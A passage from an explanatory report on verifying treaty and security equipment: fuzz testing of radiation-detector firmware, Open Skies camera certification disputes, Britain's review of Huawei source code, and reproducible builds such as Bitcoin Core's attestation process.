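Here pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the numbers of gamma rays in energy channel j on the two runs, and J is the number of channels, 1,024. Radioactive decay is random, so the two runs differ even when the host is honest. Chance alone makes the squared difference about as large as the sum of the two counts, which gives a score near 1. If the host duplicates a fraction f of the gamma rays, the score rises by roughly f²N/2, where N is the average count per channel. Halving f therefore cuts the rise to a quarter, and the inspector would have to measure about four times as long to detect the fraud equally well.

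In the test of the Friday-afternoon attack, the researchers set the clock at random between one and four o'clock, so about a third of the measurements fell within the hour when the hidden code was active. Of the 100 scores, 38 exceeded the alarm threshold of 2. No scores exceeded it when the system was untouched.

The second attack worked without relying on the clock. Its code compared the total number of gamma rays with the total expected from a genuine item, then dropped or duplicated some to match. Random settings change the total, so the code altered the data as it would for a fake warhead, and 70 of 100 scores exceeded the threshold. The researchers had raised that threshold to 4, probably because the detector had drifted with its surroundings. Even so, the first measurement on the untouched system scored above it, apparently because of a start-up effect. Under their rule, a single high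 score raises the alarm, so this reading would have cast suspicion on an honest host.

Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss code that activates only when it detects weapons-grade material. They tested with caesium-137, so a program that first checked the spectrum for plutonium would have behaved normally. Testing with plutonium or uranium sources would catch such code but is harder to arrange. An inspector also can't spend weeks running millions of combinations of settings.

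The method can't tell an approved update from an unapproved one. An approved update that improves the spectrum analysis would raise an alarm just as tampering does, until the inspector records a new baseline. An approved security fix might not change any output, and an unapproved change with a well-hidden trigger wouldn't either. Even with a new baseline, a match shows only that the device behaves like the approved version on the inputs tested. The inspector would need a hash to identify the installed file and fuzz testing to look for interference elsewhere in the system.

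In their January 2026 follow-up, Li and colleagues compared separate detectors and extended the method to devices that went into service before anyone had recorded a baseline. It worked on a detector from 1985 or earlier, which is encouraging for equipment that may stay in service for decades. They warn, though, that damage or a different environment could also raise the scores, so an alarm is only a reason to investigate.

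### When the output is a single bit

Fuzz testing is poorly suited to the device Sandia wants to build. Vavrek and colleagues expect it to be of limited use for information barriers, which reduce a measurement to between one and six bits. Duplicating a tenth of the gamma rays changes the whole spectrum but changes a yes-or-no result only when the object is close to the limit.

The split design may offer a way round this, because the inspector supplies the firmware. The inspector could load a diagnostic version that outputs the full spectrum, use it on an unclassified source to test the host's board, and then load the version for real measurements. The host would have to review both versions and make sure nobody ran the diagnostic one near a warhead. A board built to cheat might also detect which version it was running and work correctly only during the test.

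Peter Marleau, another author of the split design, has worked on an instrument that needs hardly any code. Marleau's final report on the COGNIZANT project (2025) describes a detector inside a patterned mask, with an object on either side. One half of the mask is the inverse of the other, so if the objects are identical, the detector counts radiation at the same rate whichever way the mask faces. The inspectors set upper and lower alarm limits on a simple counter, and after each measurement they check that neither alarm has gone off, without ever seeing the count.

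The procedure eliminates the digital computer and the data analysis. It still needs one warhead that both sides already accept as genuine, and Marleau notes that small fluctuations over many measurements could reveal something about the design. But the inspectors can change the limits themselves with a setting on the counter, whereas the AVNG would have needed a new binary.

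## Open Skies cameras: equipment changes that every treaty party could block

Unlike the AVNG and Sandia's split design, observation cameras have been used under a treaty, and for almost nineteen years the United States and Russia had to approve each other's new models. The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) lets its parties fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory and photograph whatever is in the open. It came into force in January 2002 and had 34 parties at its largest, from Canada to Russia. Each party must accept a set number of flights a year, which was 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. Both the observing and the observed state receive copies of the images.

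The observed state is the host, and the observing state is the inspector. The aircraft usually belongs to the inspector, so the host mainly worries that the camera will capture too much detail. The treaty therefore requires optical and video cameras to have a *ground resolution*, the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground still appear separate, no finer than 30 centimetres. According to *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019), pictures at that limit show major military vehicles but not the antenna on a tank. The host may instead insist on supplying the aircraft, in which case the inspector worries that the camera will capture too little.

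### A limit that the host can check by altitude

Annex D of the *Treaty on Open Skies* sets out the procedure for formal approval, which the treaty calls "certification". A state with a new aircraft or sensor gives the others at least 60 days' notice of a seven-day examination. Each party may send up to four people, and no more than 40 may attend in all, unless they agree otherwise. At least two weeks beforehand, the owner sends those attending a description of every part of each sensor, with photographs and operating instructions. The visitors then have up to three eight-hour periods with the aircraft on the ground. They may take measurements but may not alter or damage anything, and the owner must open any panel that is in the way.

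Next, the aircraft flies over a calibration target, a set of black and white bars in groups of different widths. The narrowest bars that still appear separate in the picture give the resolution at that height. From such pictures the experts work out H_min, the lowest height at which the camera stays within the 30-centimetre limit. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994) gives the rule for using this figure on each leg of a flight:

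A = E + H_min

E is the highest ground on the leg, and A is the lowest altitude at which the camera may operate. With an H_min of 1,130 metres and ground at 400 metres, the crew must stay above 1,530 metres. If the air is ten degrees colder than the standard atmosphere, the altimeter reads too high, and the rule adds 10/288 of the 1,530 metres, or about 53 metres.

The host's monitors on board can therefore enforce the limit by watching the altitude, without access to the inside of the camera, as long as the relation between height and resolution stays the same. The host also provides a calibration target near the airfield. Either side can ask the crew to fly over it during a mission, so the camera can be tested again long after its approval.

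After the examination, the participants write a joint report. If they agree on its contents, the aircraft type and its sensors are formally approved, and the approval covers all identical aircraft. If they don't agree, the aircraft may not make observation flights until they resolve the issue. Annex D sets no deadline for resolving it and doesn't provide for a vote. A state that didn't attend can't reject the result, so in effect the rule requires approval from every state that attends (n-of-n approval).

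### Pictures that software can sharpen

Until 2013 the parties used only film. Orych (2015), in *Entering the digital era of the Open Skies Treaty*, explains that the resolution of a film negative cannot be improved after exposure, whereas several kinds of processing can improve the resolution of a digital image. The height at which a digital camera reaches the resolution limit therefore depends on its software as well as its hardware. One pixel covers a strip of ground p × H / f wide, where p is the width of the pixel, H the height and f the focal length of the lens. Spitzer lists pixels of 4.6 micrometres and lenses from 23 millimetres upwards for a new German aircraft. With the shortest lens, one pixel covers 31 centimetres at 1,550 metres, the height planned for the low-altitude cameras. Software that combines several overlapping samples can extract finer detail from the same height,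 even after the aircraft has landed.

The parties worked on this problem from 2006 in a working group of the Open Skies Consultative Commission, the body in Vienna where they decide how to carry out the treaty. They first excluded designs they could not control. Some aerial cameras build up a picture line by line, using two rows of detectors offset by half a pixel to make the image almost twice as sharp. Orych reports that the experts found no physical way to verify that this mode was switched off, so they banned such cameras, and later all optical line scanners.

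They ran experiments for the remaining cameras. Some cameras combine several overlapping pictures into one, so Polish experts tested whether the areas of overlap were sharper than the rest. Almost 110 observers made more than 2,000 estimates of H_min, which showed no difference. American experts examined the programs that reconstruct colour from sensors whose pixels each record only one colour, and found that the choice of program had an insignificant effect on resolution.

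The parties also agreed to keep only the images after a flight, in a single common file format, and to erase everything else. According to Spitzer, inspectors and experts from both sides attend the processing, copying and erasure and check the results. The owner must document the software for all parties and submit the documentation, with the results of its own test flights, before a preliminary event and the formal examination. Spitzer's list of steps does not include reading the source code.

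Approval therefore rested mainly on the pictures. A program that sharpened images only on certain dates would pass, which is the weakness White identified in testing by inputs. Such a program would be less useful to a cheat here because the host would receive the sharpened images too. The greater danger is that the inspector could keep a hidden copy of the raw data and process it at home, so the erasure checks are as important as the resolution test.

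The rules for digital cameras took years to write. The OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010) records that the working group restarted in 2005 after more than seven years of inactivity. In 2008 the group met with seven camera manufacturers for a week. The commission adopted the rules in May 2010 and a decision on image processing soon after. By then Kodak had stopped making two of the three films it produced for Open Skies, so the parties could not keep using the old equipment indefinitely. No parliament had to ratify the change, because the treaty lets the commission update the sensor categories without a formal amendment.

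### When a change needs fresh approval

Under Article IV, a state may replace or add sensors, or amend the technical information about them, on 90 days' notice. Replacement and additional sensors also need formal approval before their first observation flight. The article was written for film and does not mention software. A new version of an image-processing program might count as amended information, which requires only notice, or as a different sensor, which requires the full examination.

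Orych's account suggests that the second reading is right for any change that could affect the pictures. Every new configuration, meaning a particular combination of sensor, aircraft, film and optics, must be approved, and the examiners also check the proposed processing. Orych and Spitzer describe no shorter approval process for a corrected version of software that the parties have already approved.

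If a party suspects from experience that a camera no longer matches the approved one, the treaty requires the owner to repair, adjust or replace it and, on request, demonstrate the match on the aircraft's next mission. This can fix a worn shutter but not a flaw in the approved software, because the approved state includes the flaw.

Even an unchanged camera needed new approval when it moved to another aircraft, because the parties approved the aircraft and its sensors together, so each move gave the other parties another chance to object. When Russia wanted to use its digital camera on a Tu-154, a State Department spokesperson said it could not do so over any party's territory until all parties agreed, according to UNIAN's *US to review compliance of Russia's new digital sensor*.

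### Two American refusals

The United States held up Russian equipment twice, in 2013 and in 2018:

- 21–27 September 2013: Russia presented the OSDCAM4060, a digital camera system with forty lenses, to 58 experts from 22 states. It was the first examination of a digital camera, and Orych writes that it raised new problems for the working group. The United States did not sign.
- 2 June 2014: A State Department source said that the United States had approved the camera for the An-30B aircraft, as reported in TASS's *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights*. The first digital mission took place over Poland in July.
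- 2016: The parties approved the camera on further aircraft. According to Russian Aviation, Russia had by then run about 300 flight and ground tests in three years, and 50 foreign experts had attended a preliminary event that April.
- 21–29 May 2018: Russia held the first stage for its new Tu-214ON, with four demonstration flights, as described in Shephard Media's *Russia begins Tu-214ON certification* (2018).
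- 2–11 September 2018: At Kubinka, near Moscow, 72 experts from 23 states examined the aircraft. Every head of delegation signed the report except the American.
- 24 September 2018: The United States signed in Vienna.

In the first dispute, American opponents feared that the camera could see more than Russia had stated and Russia could manipulate the digital data to deceive the other parties. TASS described heated debates in Washington and said the Pentagon was opposed. Spitzer attributes the eight-month delay to agencies suspicious of the camera's potential for gathering information.

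These objections had a technical basis, since software can sharpen a digital image and the examination had exposed gaps in the procedure. The parties later worked on those gaps. In June 2015 the American under secretary of state Rose Gottemoeller thanked them for agreeing "improved technical decisions" for future digital examinations, according to Brookings' *The case for Open Skies*. But according to Spitzer, the argument that prevailed in Washington was that 30-centimetre resolution from a digital camera is equivalent to 30-centimetre resolution from film.

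That settled the question of resolution, which the treaty limited. The new cameras also recorded colour and near-infrared light, which can expose camouflage made of cut and dying vegetation. A state could reasonably dislike this, but it had no ground for refusal because the 2010 rules allowed both colour and near-infrared imaging.

According to The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* (2018), some members of Congress tried in 2014 to bar any spending on approving new Russian aircraft or sensors, whether or not the equipment met the treaty's requirements. They settled for a report on the security implications of each Russian upgrade.

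The second refusal is harder to explain on technical grounds. Sergei Ryzhkov, who headed Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, said the American delegate gave no reasons and cited "direct instructions from Washington". In TASS's *US refuses to certify Russian plane for Open Skies Treaty inspections*, Ryzhkov called the refusal a breach of the treaty and accused the United States of putting politics above compliance because it was five to seven years behind in digital equipment.

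A week after the refusal, the American under secretary of state Andrea Thompson told a Senate committee that the government "had to consult with some additional technical experts". Reif (2018), in *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*, notes that Thompson did not say what the experts discussed or why they had not done so earlier. The State Department then announced that its review had found the aircraft and sensor in full compliance. Other Russian aircraft already carried the camera, and the analyst Steffan Watkins, quoted in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says*, saw no technical or treaty-related reason for the refusal. A new aircraft can change a camera's H_min, for example because of the window in front of the camera, but that question should have been settled at the Kubinka examination.

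The United States also accused Russia of violating the treaty by limiting flights over Kaliningrad, Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. Defense News (2018) reported that Senator Tom Cotton responded to Russia's complaint about the Tu-214ON by citing Kaliningrad and calling for withdrawal from the treaty. Whether such disputes caused the refusal is unknown. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, writes that the US government never published its reasons.

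### What unanimity cost

Vetoes took up a small part of the approval time. Eight years passed between the start of work on digital cameras and the first digital mission, and the American refusal accounted for eight months of that. The Tu-214ON took about four months from the preliminary event to the last signature, including thirteen days for the refusal. Most of the time went into writing rules, testing and preparing, and a majority vote would have saved little of it.

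The treaty did not force an end to either dispute. The other parties could not outvote the United States or set it a deadline, and both times American officials made the decision. The United States also had a reason to give way that does not appear in the official explanations. Its film cameras were becoming obsolete, and it would need Russia's signature to replace them with digital ones, as it planned to do. A state that expects to seek approval for its own equipment is probably less willing to block another's. This restraint would be weaker for the monitor at B's door, where only one state's building is under observation.

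The treaty also let a state refuse to approve equipment without explaining why. A host that prohibits an observation flight must state the facts at once and send all parties a written explanation within seven days, but Annex D puts no such duty on a state that declines to sign an approval report. In 2018, a written objection would have let the other 22 delegations judge whether there was anything to fix.

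Delay was tolerable because the older equipment still worked. Russia could fly film cameras while it waited for approval in 2013 and 2014, and it had other approved aircraft in 2018. Delay would be riskier for a monitor with a known security flaw.

The commission acts only if no party objects, and disputes unrelated to equipment did far more damage there than disputes over equipment. It could take no decisions from January 2011 to July 2012 because Greece and Turkey disagreed over whether Cyprus's application to join belonged on the agenda. The rules for digital cameras would have waited eighteen months if they had not been ready before January 2011. Georgia, in its dispute with Russia over Abkhazia and South Ossetia, later refused to agree to the flight quotas for 2018. This stopped all regular flights that year, whereas the refusal to sign for the Tu-214ON had grounded one type of aircraft.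 Reif (2019), in *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*, reports that the only treaty flight in 2018 was a special one over Ukraine in December.

### After the withdrawals

The United States left the treaty in November 2020. Russia announced its withdrawal two months later, and it took effect on 18 December 2021, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. The approval procedure still applies to the remaining 32 parties, but no longer to the two states whose rivalry had tested it. NATO members had also agreed not to fly over one another and had flown mostly over Russia and Belarus.

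## Huawei's code under British review

Huawei is a Chinese company whose equipment carries phone and internet traffic in British networks. The British government had been managing the risks of that equipment since about 2004, and in November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement between the government and the company. A few dozen people there spent years reading Huawei's source code, whereas Open Skies examiners judged a camera mainly by the pictures it took.

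Britain combined the roles of host and inspector, which a treaty separates. Like a host, it had the equipment on its territory, and like an inspector, it relied on the equipment to work as the maker described. Huawei wrote the original code and every update. The case resembles that of the monitor at B's door if a company in A makes the monitor and B wants to know what each new version does.

### Reviewers on Huawei's payroll

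Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff. The staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the government ran the checks. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), new recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, typically after six months, and three recruits failed the checks and had to leave. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

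Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had assumed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, ran the centre. In 2013, on learning that Huawei ran it, the committee called this a "self-policing arrangement" that was unlikely to provide enough assurance, or to be seen to provide it. It recommended that the staff become GCHQ employees, and the UK Government (2013) printed this recommendation in its reply. ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BTs Chinese Kit* (2013) noted that the centre was only then approaching full operation, more than seven years after the operator BT had awarded Huawei a contract.

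Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, reviewed the centre in 2013 and decided that its staff should remain Huawei employees. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) explains that, as employees, they had full access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. GCHQ staff would have been hindered by the non-disclosure agreements between Huawei and its hundreds of suppliers. Kouzes and colleagues had similar trouble on a smaller scale when they asked eight vendors for documentation. In exchange for keeping the staff at Huawei, GCHQ would lead the appointment of the centre's senior staff, and a new Oversight Board would check each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

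The board began work in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from government departments and network operators. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed. The members agreed the reports of 2018 to 2021 unanimously, so Huawei's representatives accepted the criticisms in them.

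The government also had final approval over what the centre examined. Each year the operators, the NCSC and the centre drew up a programme together, and an NCSC technical director approved it. The aim was to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years.

Security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year at the government's expense. They examined budgets, hiring, purchasing, planning, reporting and Huawei's cooperation, but not the quality of the technical work. They found no major concerns. The most persistent problem was late delivery. Huawei had 12 weeks to supply hardware and 30 days to supply source code, and in 2019 it was late with five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests. One delay held up a review. Thirty days would be a long wait if the code were a security fix.

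The centre could review code thoroughly, but it had no power to stop an operator from installing a product, and no particular body was responsible for formal approval. The HCSEC Oversight Board described one case in which an operator deployed a text-messaging system despite problems raised in the evaluation, on the expectation that it would move to the next version. A year later it had not done so.

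### The code on the desk and the code in the network

Reviewing source code is useful only if the reviewers know that the equipment runs a binary made from it. The British reports call this link *binary equivalence*. The centre would build a product from the source code it held and compare the result with the version Huawei had released. The reviewers had to be able to explain any difference between the two, which is a looser test than a reproducible build, in which every bit must match.

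The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. Huawei's delivery team in China had been sending only the part of the source code that covered the features British operators had bought. In December 2016, Huawei promised to deliver all the code and the means to build it. It sent everything again during 2017, ahead of the deadline, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

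Even with all the code, Huawei itself could not build most products the same way twice. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) gives the causes that the centre found:

- The virtual machines on which Huawei built its software were not clean. Many still held source code and other leftovers from earlier builds.
- Many build tools were long out of support. Some gave different results from the same input, or changed how they optimised the code according to a setting on the machine.
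- Version control was poor. Components with the same version number differed significantly, and some components went back to an older version in a newer release of the product.

The last fault could defeat rollback protection, because a device would accept a release with a higher sequence number even if one of its components were an older version with a flaw that engineers had already fixed.

The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings. In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2017) still concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". A year later the board offered "only limited assurance", largely because nobody could trace the code reviewed at Banbury to the programs running in the networks.

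By the 2018 report, Huawei and the centre had built one product repeatably, a piece of broadband equipment. They expected to finish three more within months and all the rest by mid-2020. According to the 2019 report, no operator had been able to install the repeatable version, because it depended on versions of other software that the British networks did not have, and the centre had not finished checking the other three. The board doubted whether the programme was worth continuing, and the centre and the NCSC agreed that Huawei would do better to redo its whole build process from scratch.

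The centre still verified eight product builds during 2019, which gave real confidence that it had inspected the software of those products. But the HCSEC Oversight Board called each one a "bespoke project", not a routine result of Huawei's build process, and the NCSC did not believe that Huawei could keep doing this. Each project covers one version, and the next patch produces a binary that nobody has yet linked to its source code. For a device that needs regular updates, every release has to be linked to its source code with little extra work.

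The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) again counts eight builds, this time for 2020, and calls the progress in line with expectations. Huawei had promised binary equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. No later public report shows whether Huawei kept that promise.

The board also noted in its 2019 report that binary equivalence, a proven link between source and binary, gives no assurance of the code's quality or security. This was a practical concern with Huawei's products, because the centre kept finding serious flaws in the source code it read.

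### Five versions of one base station

In 2019 the centre completed 42 evaluations of single products, four of whole network installations and eight special reports. With 34 to 39 staff, including managers, it spent roughly eight person-months on each piece of work. Huawei's products were too large to read in full, and the centre could keep this pace only because it had built tools to scan code automatically.

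The number of versions added to the reviewers' work. Huawei supplied Britain's four mobile operators with five versions of the same 5G base station. It said all five belonged to one product line, but the patches that separated them were so large that the reviewers had to treat each version as a separate program. The NCSC had wanted a single version for all British operators that was also widely used in other countries. Huawei said its versions came from a global line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this, so Britain could not benefit from reviews done elsewhere.

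Reviewers save effort on an update by reading only the changed code and the code that depends on it. They can rely on their earlier work for most of the program if a patch changes 2 per cent of it, but for little if the patch rewrites much of it. A maker that sends large rewrites can exhaust its reviewers without refusing them anything. When a program has several versions, a flaw found in one may also exist in the others. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that it was hard to be confident that Huawei had fixed in one build what HCSEC had found in another.

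The software in a 4G base station shows why the reviewers needed so long. One version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common library for encrypting traffic, in four different releases, along with 304 partial copies. The next version had only six full copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

The reviewers also checked whether Huawei followed its own rule against functions that copy data without checking that it fits the space available. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, about 11 per cent of the calls to one family of copying functions went to unsafe variants. Some lines in the source code gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one, which would have misled a reader. White had warned that such names could fool an expert reader. The oversight board thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad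 coding practice rather than fix it".

The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Darroch's 2013 review had likewise attributed the flaws found by then to design weaknesses or coding errors. However, the source code cannot settle whether a flaw was deliberate, because one written to look careless would be hard to distinguish in a program with hundreds of careless flaws. Poor workmanship is therefore a problem for an agreement between rivals even if both sides are honest, and a state could reasonably refuse to review code below an agreed standard.

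### Who learns of a flaw, and when

From 2012 the centre reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. The NCSC assessed the risk to the country, the operators protected their networks, and Huawei prepared a fix. If Huawei, which employed the reviewers, had heard first, it could have played down a finding or, in the worst case, passed it to the Chinese state while British networks were exposed. The auditors also checked this rule, and in 2019 they found three reports, all on low-impact flaws, that had reached Huawei before the government or the operators. The centre then changed its software so that nobody could create a report for Huawei until one for the British side existed.

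The one exception was that the centre could delay sending Huawei the full details of a flaw of national significance so that Britain could protect itself first. The HCSEC Oversight Board states that this happened in 2019 and gives no further details.

In the same year the centre found critical flaws in the code that Huawei's fixed broadband equipment uses to handle messages from users. Operators had to take "extraordinary action" to limit the risk. The board does not say whether these were the flaws whose details the centre withheld.

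Huawei patched the flaws on time, but the patch added a command that switched off the product's additional layers of protection. The HCSEC Oversight Board treated this as a major new flaw and as a sign that Huawei's developers did not understand security. The NCSC had also told Huawei to rewrite the message-handling code completely, but by the end of 2019 Huawei had rewritten only part of it. HCSEC examined the revised code again, and the board reported that Huawei had fixed all the flaws by the end of 2020.

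This example supports giving urgent fixes a second review, even if the first has to be short. An approver who checked that the patch removed the reported flaws, but not what it added, would have passed it.

A slower case involved an operating system that Huawei bought from another company and used on a very large number of circuit boards. The maker was due to end normal support in 2020, but Huawei planned to support its products for longer. The NCSC noticed this gap, which Huawei had missed, on a visit to Shenzhen in September 2017. A flaw in any program on this system could expose everything else running on the same board, so the British side wanted it replaced. Work in the networks took 18 months to begin.

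By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the boards. They dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, and 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, which left 25 per cent. Many boards needed a visit from an engineer, and some had too little memory for the new operating system, so operators had to replace the hardware. The new system was Huawei's own, and the NCSC found that Huawei's plans for maintaining it were not sustainable.

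The replacement took years even though nobody vetoed anything and the operators, the government and Huawei all wanted it. A treaty could shorten such delays by requiring every component of a device to have a supplier, or an agreed substitute, for as long as the device stays in service.

### What the reviewer learns

The centre existed because Britain feared what Huawei might have put in its code. A maker that opens its code to a foreign government worries instead that the reviewers will find flaws and not report some of them. Huawei had reason to worry, because its equipment was in use in 140 countries and the reports went to the NCSC, part of an agency that also gathers intelligence. During the delay in 2019, Britain knew more about a serious flaw in Huawei's equipment than Huawei did. Nothing suggests that the British government exploited the flaw elsewhere.

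American officials had the same worry about Russia. In June 2017 Reuters reported that Cisco, IBM, SAP and other Western companies had let Russian agencies, or laboratories working for them, examine the source code of security products such as firewalls and antivirus programs. Russia required the reviews before allowing the products to be sold there, and said it was looking for hidden access for foreign spies. The companies said the reviews took place in secure rooms where nobody could copy or alter the code. Symantec had stopped allowing the reviews because it doubted that one of the laboratories was independent of the Russian state.

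A second Reuters report, that October, concerned ArcSight, a product the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its networks. Its maker, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, had let a Russian company called Echelon review the source code for a Russian defence agency. Former American intelligence officials told Reuters that the review could help Russia find weaknesses in ArcSight and blind the Pentagon to an attack. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it had supervised the review at its own centre outside Russia, no code had left the building, and the reviewers had found no hidden access. Echelon's head said Echelon had to report flaws to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the maker and getting its permission.

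In January 2018 Reuters added that products from SAP, Symantec and McAfee, which American agencies used widely, had gone through similar reviews. Symantec and McAfee had stopped allowing them by then. Reuters found no cyberattack in which a review had played a part, though it would be hard to trace an attack to knowledge gained from a review.

A reviewer can remember a flaw even if the code never leaves a secure room. The danger also depends on where else the code runs. ArcSight was valuable to a Russian reviewer because the Pentagon used the same program for its own security, and a flaw in a Huawei base station might exist in dozens of countries. Letting both states review the firmware of the monitor at B's door would be safer if that firmware ran nowhere else. A flaw would then be useful only for cheating on the treaty, although that might be reason enough for B to keep a flaw it found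 secret.

Reporting rules can help with flaws that reviewers admit to finding. Under the British rule, reviewers told everyone at once, though in rare cases they told the maker later. Echelon said that it told the maker first. Telling one party first favours that party. The choice is harder between treaty rivals, because both may benefit from a flaw.

### The centre after 2021

American sanctions disrupted the centre before British policy did. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to the companies on it. It also listed Huawei's British company, which the centre was part of. The centre then had trouble obtaining some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre to a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list but was still ultimately owned by Huawei.

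The sanctions also forced Huawei to replace American components in its products. The centre expected to need more hardware analysis for the redesigned equipment, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer give enough assurance about some products. In July 2020 it advised operators to stop buying those products, and the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The United States had made the review harder without taking part in it, and designers of a shared monitor could face the same problem if its chips came from a country outside the agreement.

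The HCSEC Oversight Board also complained that a contractual matter in 2020, caused by uncertainty over a new telecoms security law, had in practice limited which products the NCSC could examine. The auditors found that Huawei's letter giving the centre's director authority over budgets and staff had lapsed on 20 December 2020. Huawei later renewed it. Both problems show how much the centre's independence relied on documents that Huawei had to sign.

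The government designated Huawei under the new law on 13 October 2022, according to the UK Government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*. Comms Business' *Huawei kit removal legal documents handed to operators* reported that the 2027 deadline had become a legal requirement. Public reporting on the centre had already ended with the 2021 report. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, attributed the decision to Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reported that work continued at Banbury, but could not establish whether anyone was still writing the reports.

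The Oversight Board has since closed. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* quotes the responsible ministry as saying that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it. The company that runs the centre seems to have survived, since CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* lists it as active six years after its founding in January 2020. Britain could end the publication and the board on its own because the arrangement was British. Two treaty states would need to agree in advance on who receives the reviewers' findings, so that neither could withhold them from the other.

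## Reproducible builds: many parties, one binary

The reviewers at Banbury needed a separate project for each version of Huawei's software to show that the released binary came from the source code they had read. If a build is reproducible, the same check takes little more than one extra build. Anyone with the source code can build it and compare the result's hash with that of the released binary, and a match shows that nobody added anything between the source code and the binary. According to *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025), Bitcoin was one of the first reproducible programs, and the Tor Browser, which hides its users' identities online, has been reproducible since 2013.

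### Why two honest builds differ

Suppose the source code for the monitor at B's door consists of two files, count.c and gamma.c. An engineer in A builds it on 3 March, and an engineer in B builds it on 5 March. Both start from identical source code and neither is cheating, but their binaries could differ in at least four ways:

| Cause | A's binary | B's binary | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Start-up message gives 3 March | Start-up message gives 5 March | Use one fixed date |
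| Folder | Error message contains /home/anna/monitor/count.c | Error message contains /srv/build/count.c | Use the same folder name, or shorten the path |
| File order | Code from count.c comes first | Code from gamma.c comes first | Sort the files by a fixed rule |
| Compiler | Version 15.2 | Version 14.2 | Use the same version and settings |

The C language has a built-in word that the compiler replaces with the current date. Programmers can delete it or set the variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which gives the build tools a date to use instead of the clock. Another built-in word inserts the location of the source file on the builder's disk. A build script that reads every file in a folder gets them in the order the disk lists them, which determines where each function ends up in the binary. Sorting the names solves this only if both computers use the same sorting rule, because alphabetical order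 varies with the language setting. Two versions of a compiler may also produce different instructions for the same line.

One small difference can cause many others. A's path is eight characters longer than B's, so the data stored after it may move by eight bytes, which changes every instruction that refers to that data. Dasharo's *Reproducible build verification*, a guide to checking open-source laptop firmware, shows this effect in two binaries whose source code differed only in the version number. Some memory addresses had changed, and blocks of code had moved. Comparing hashes can't distinguish these changes from an attack, so engineers use diffoscope, a tool that unpacks both files and lists the differences.

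Signatures cause a different kind of mismatch. Dasharo's released firmware contains a signature made with Dasharo's private key, so its hash differs from that of a copy an outsider builds. Dasharo wrote a program that compares everything except the signature. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the signature in a separate file.

Parties rebuilding a binary often lack some detail of the original build. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 programs that run in secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor. Only 27 came with both source code and an official binary or hash. The researchers reproduced ten of these, three only after the developers supplied unpublished details. One build needed the name of a folder on the developers' build server. Another program's instructions named a different operating system from the one used for the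 release. Two more could never match because each build generated a new security certificate and included it in the protected code.

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) treats verification as a separate requirement, under which outsiders must also be able to recover the exact source code, tools and instructions that produced a given binary. Tools that record every component help. In Wilde and colleagues' sample, three of the seven non-academic projects that used such tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that named no particular build system.

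### How Bitcoin's builders sign a release

Bitcoin Core, the main program of the Bitcoin network, has a procedure that lets strangers vouch for a binary. Kaburu's *Bitcoin Core Guix Attestation Guide* describes the steps for taking part in it for version 31.0.

1. The maintainers put a version tag on one exact state of the source code.
2. Each builder fetches that source code and builds it with Guix, a package manager that assembles the same set of tools on every machine.
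3. A script computes the hash of each binary, writes the hashes to a file and signs the file with the builder's own key.
4. The builder adds the file and the signature to a public collection, which has a folder for every version and signer.
5. Windows and macOS expect programs to carry a signature from a recognised developer. The holders of those keys publish these signatures as separate files, and the builders attach them to their own binaries, hash the results and sign a second list.
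6. Another script compares each builder's hashes with everyone else's.

Anyone with a suitable computer can take part, and a user can check a downloaded file against the second list. The first list covers the binaries before the developers sign them, so builders can find a mismatch before anyone uses the signing keys. A builder's signature confirms only that compiling the tagged source code produced binaries with these hashes, and the builder need not have read the code.

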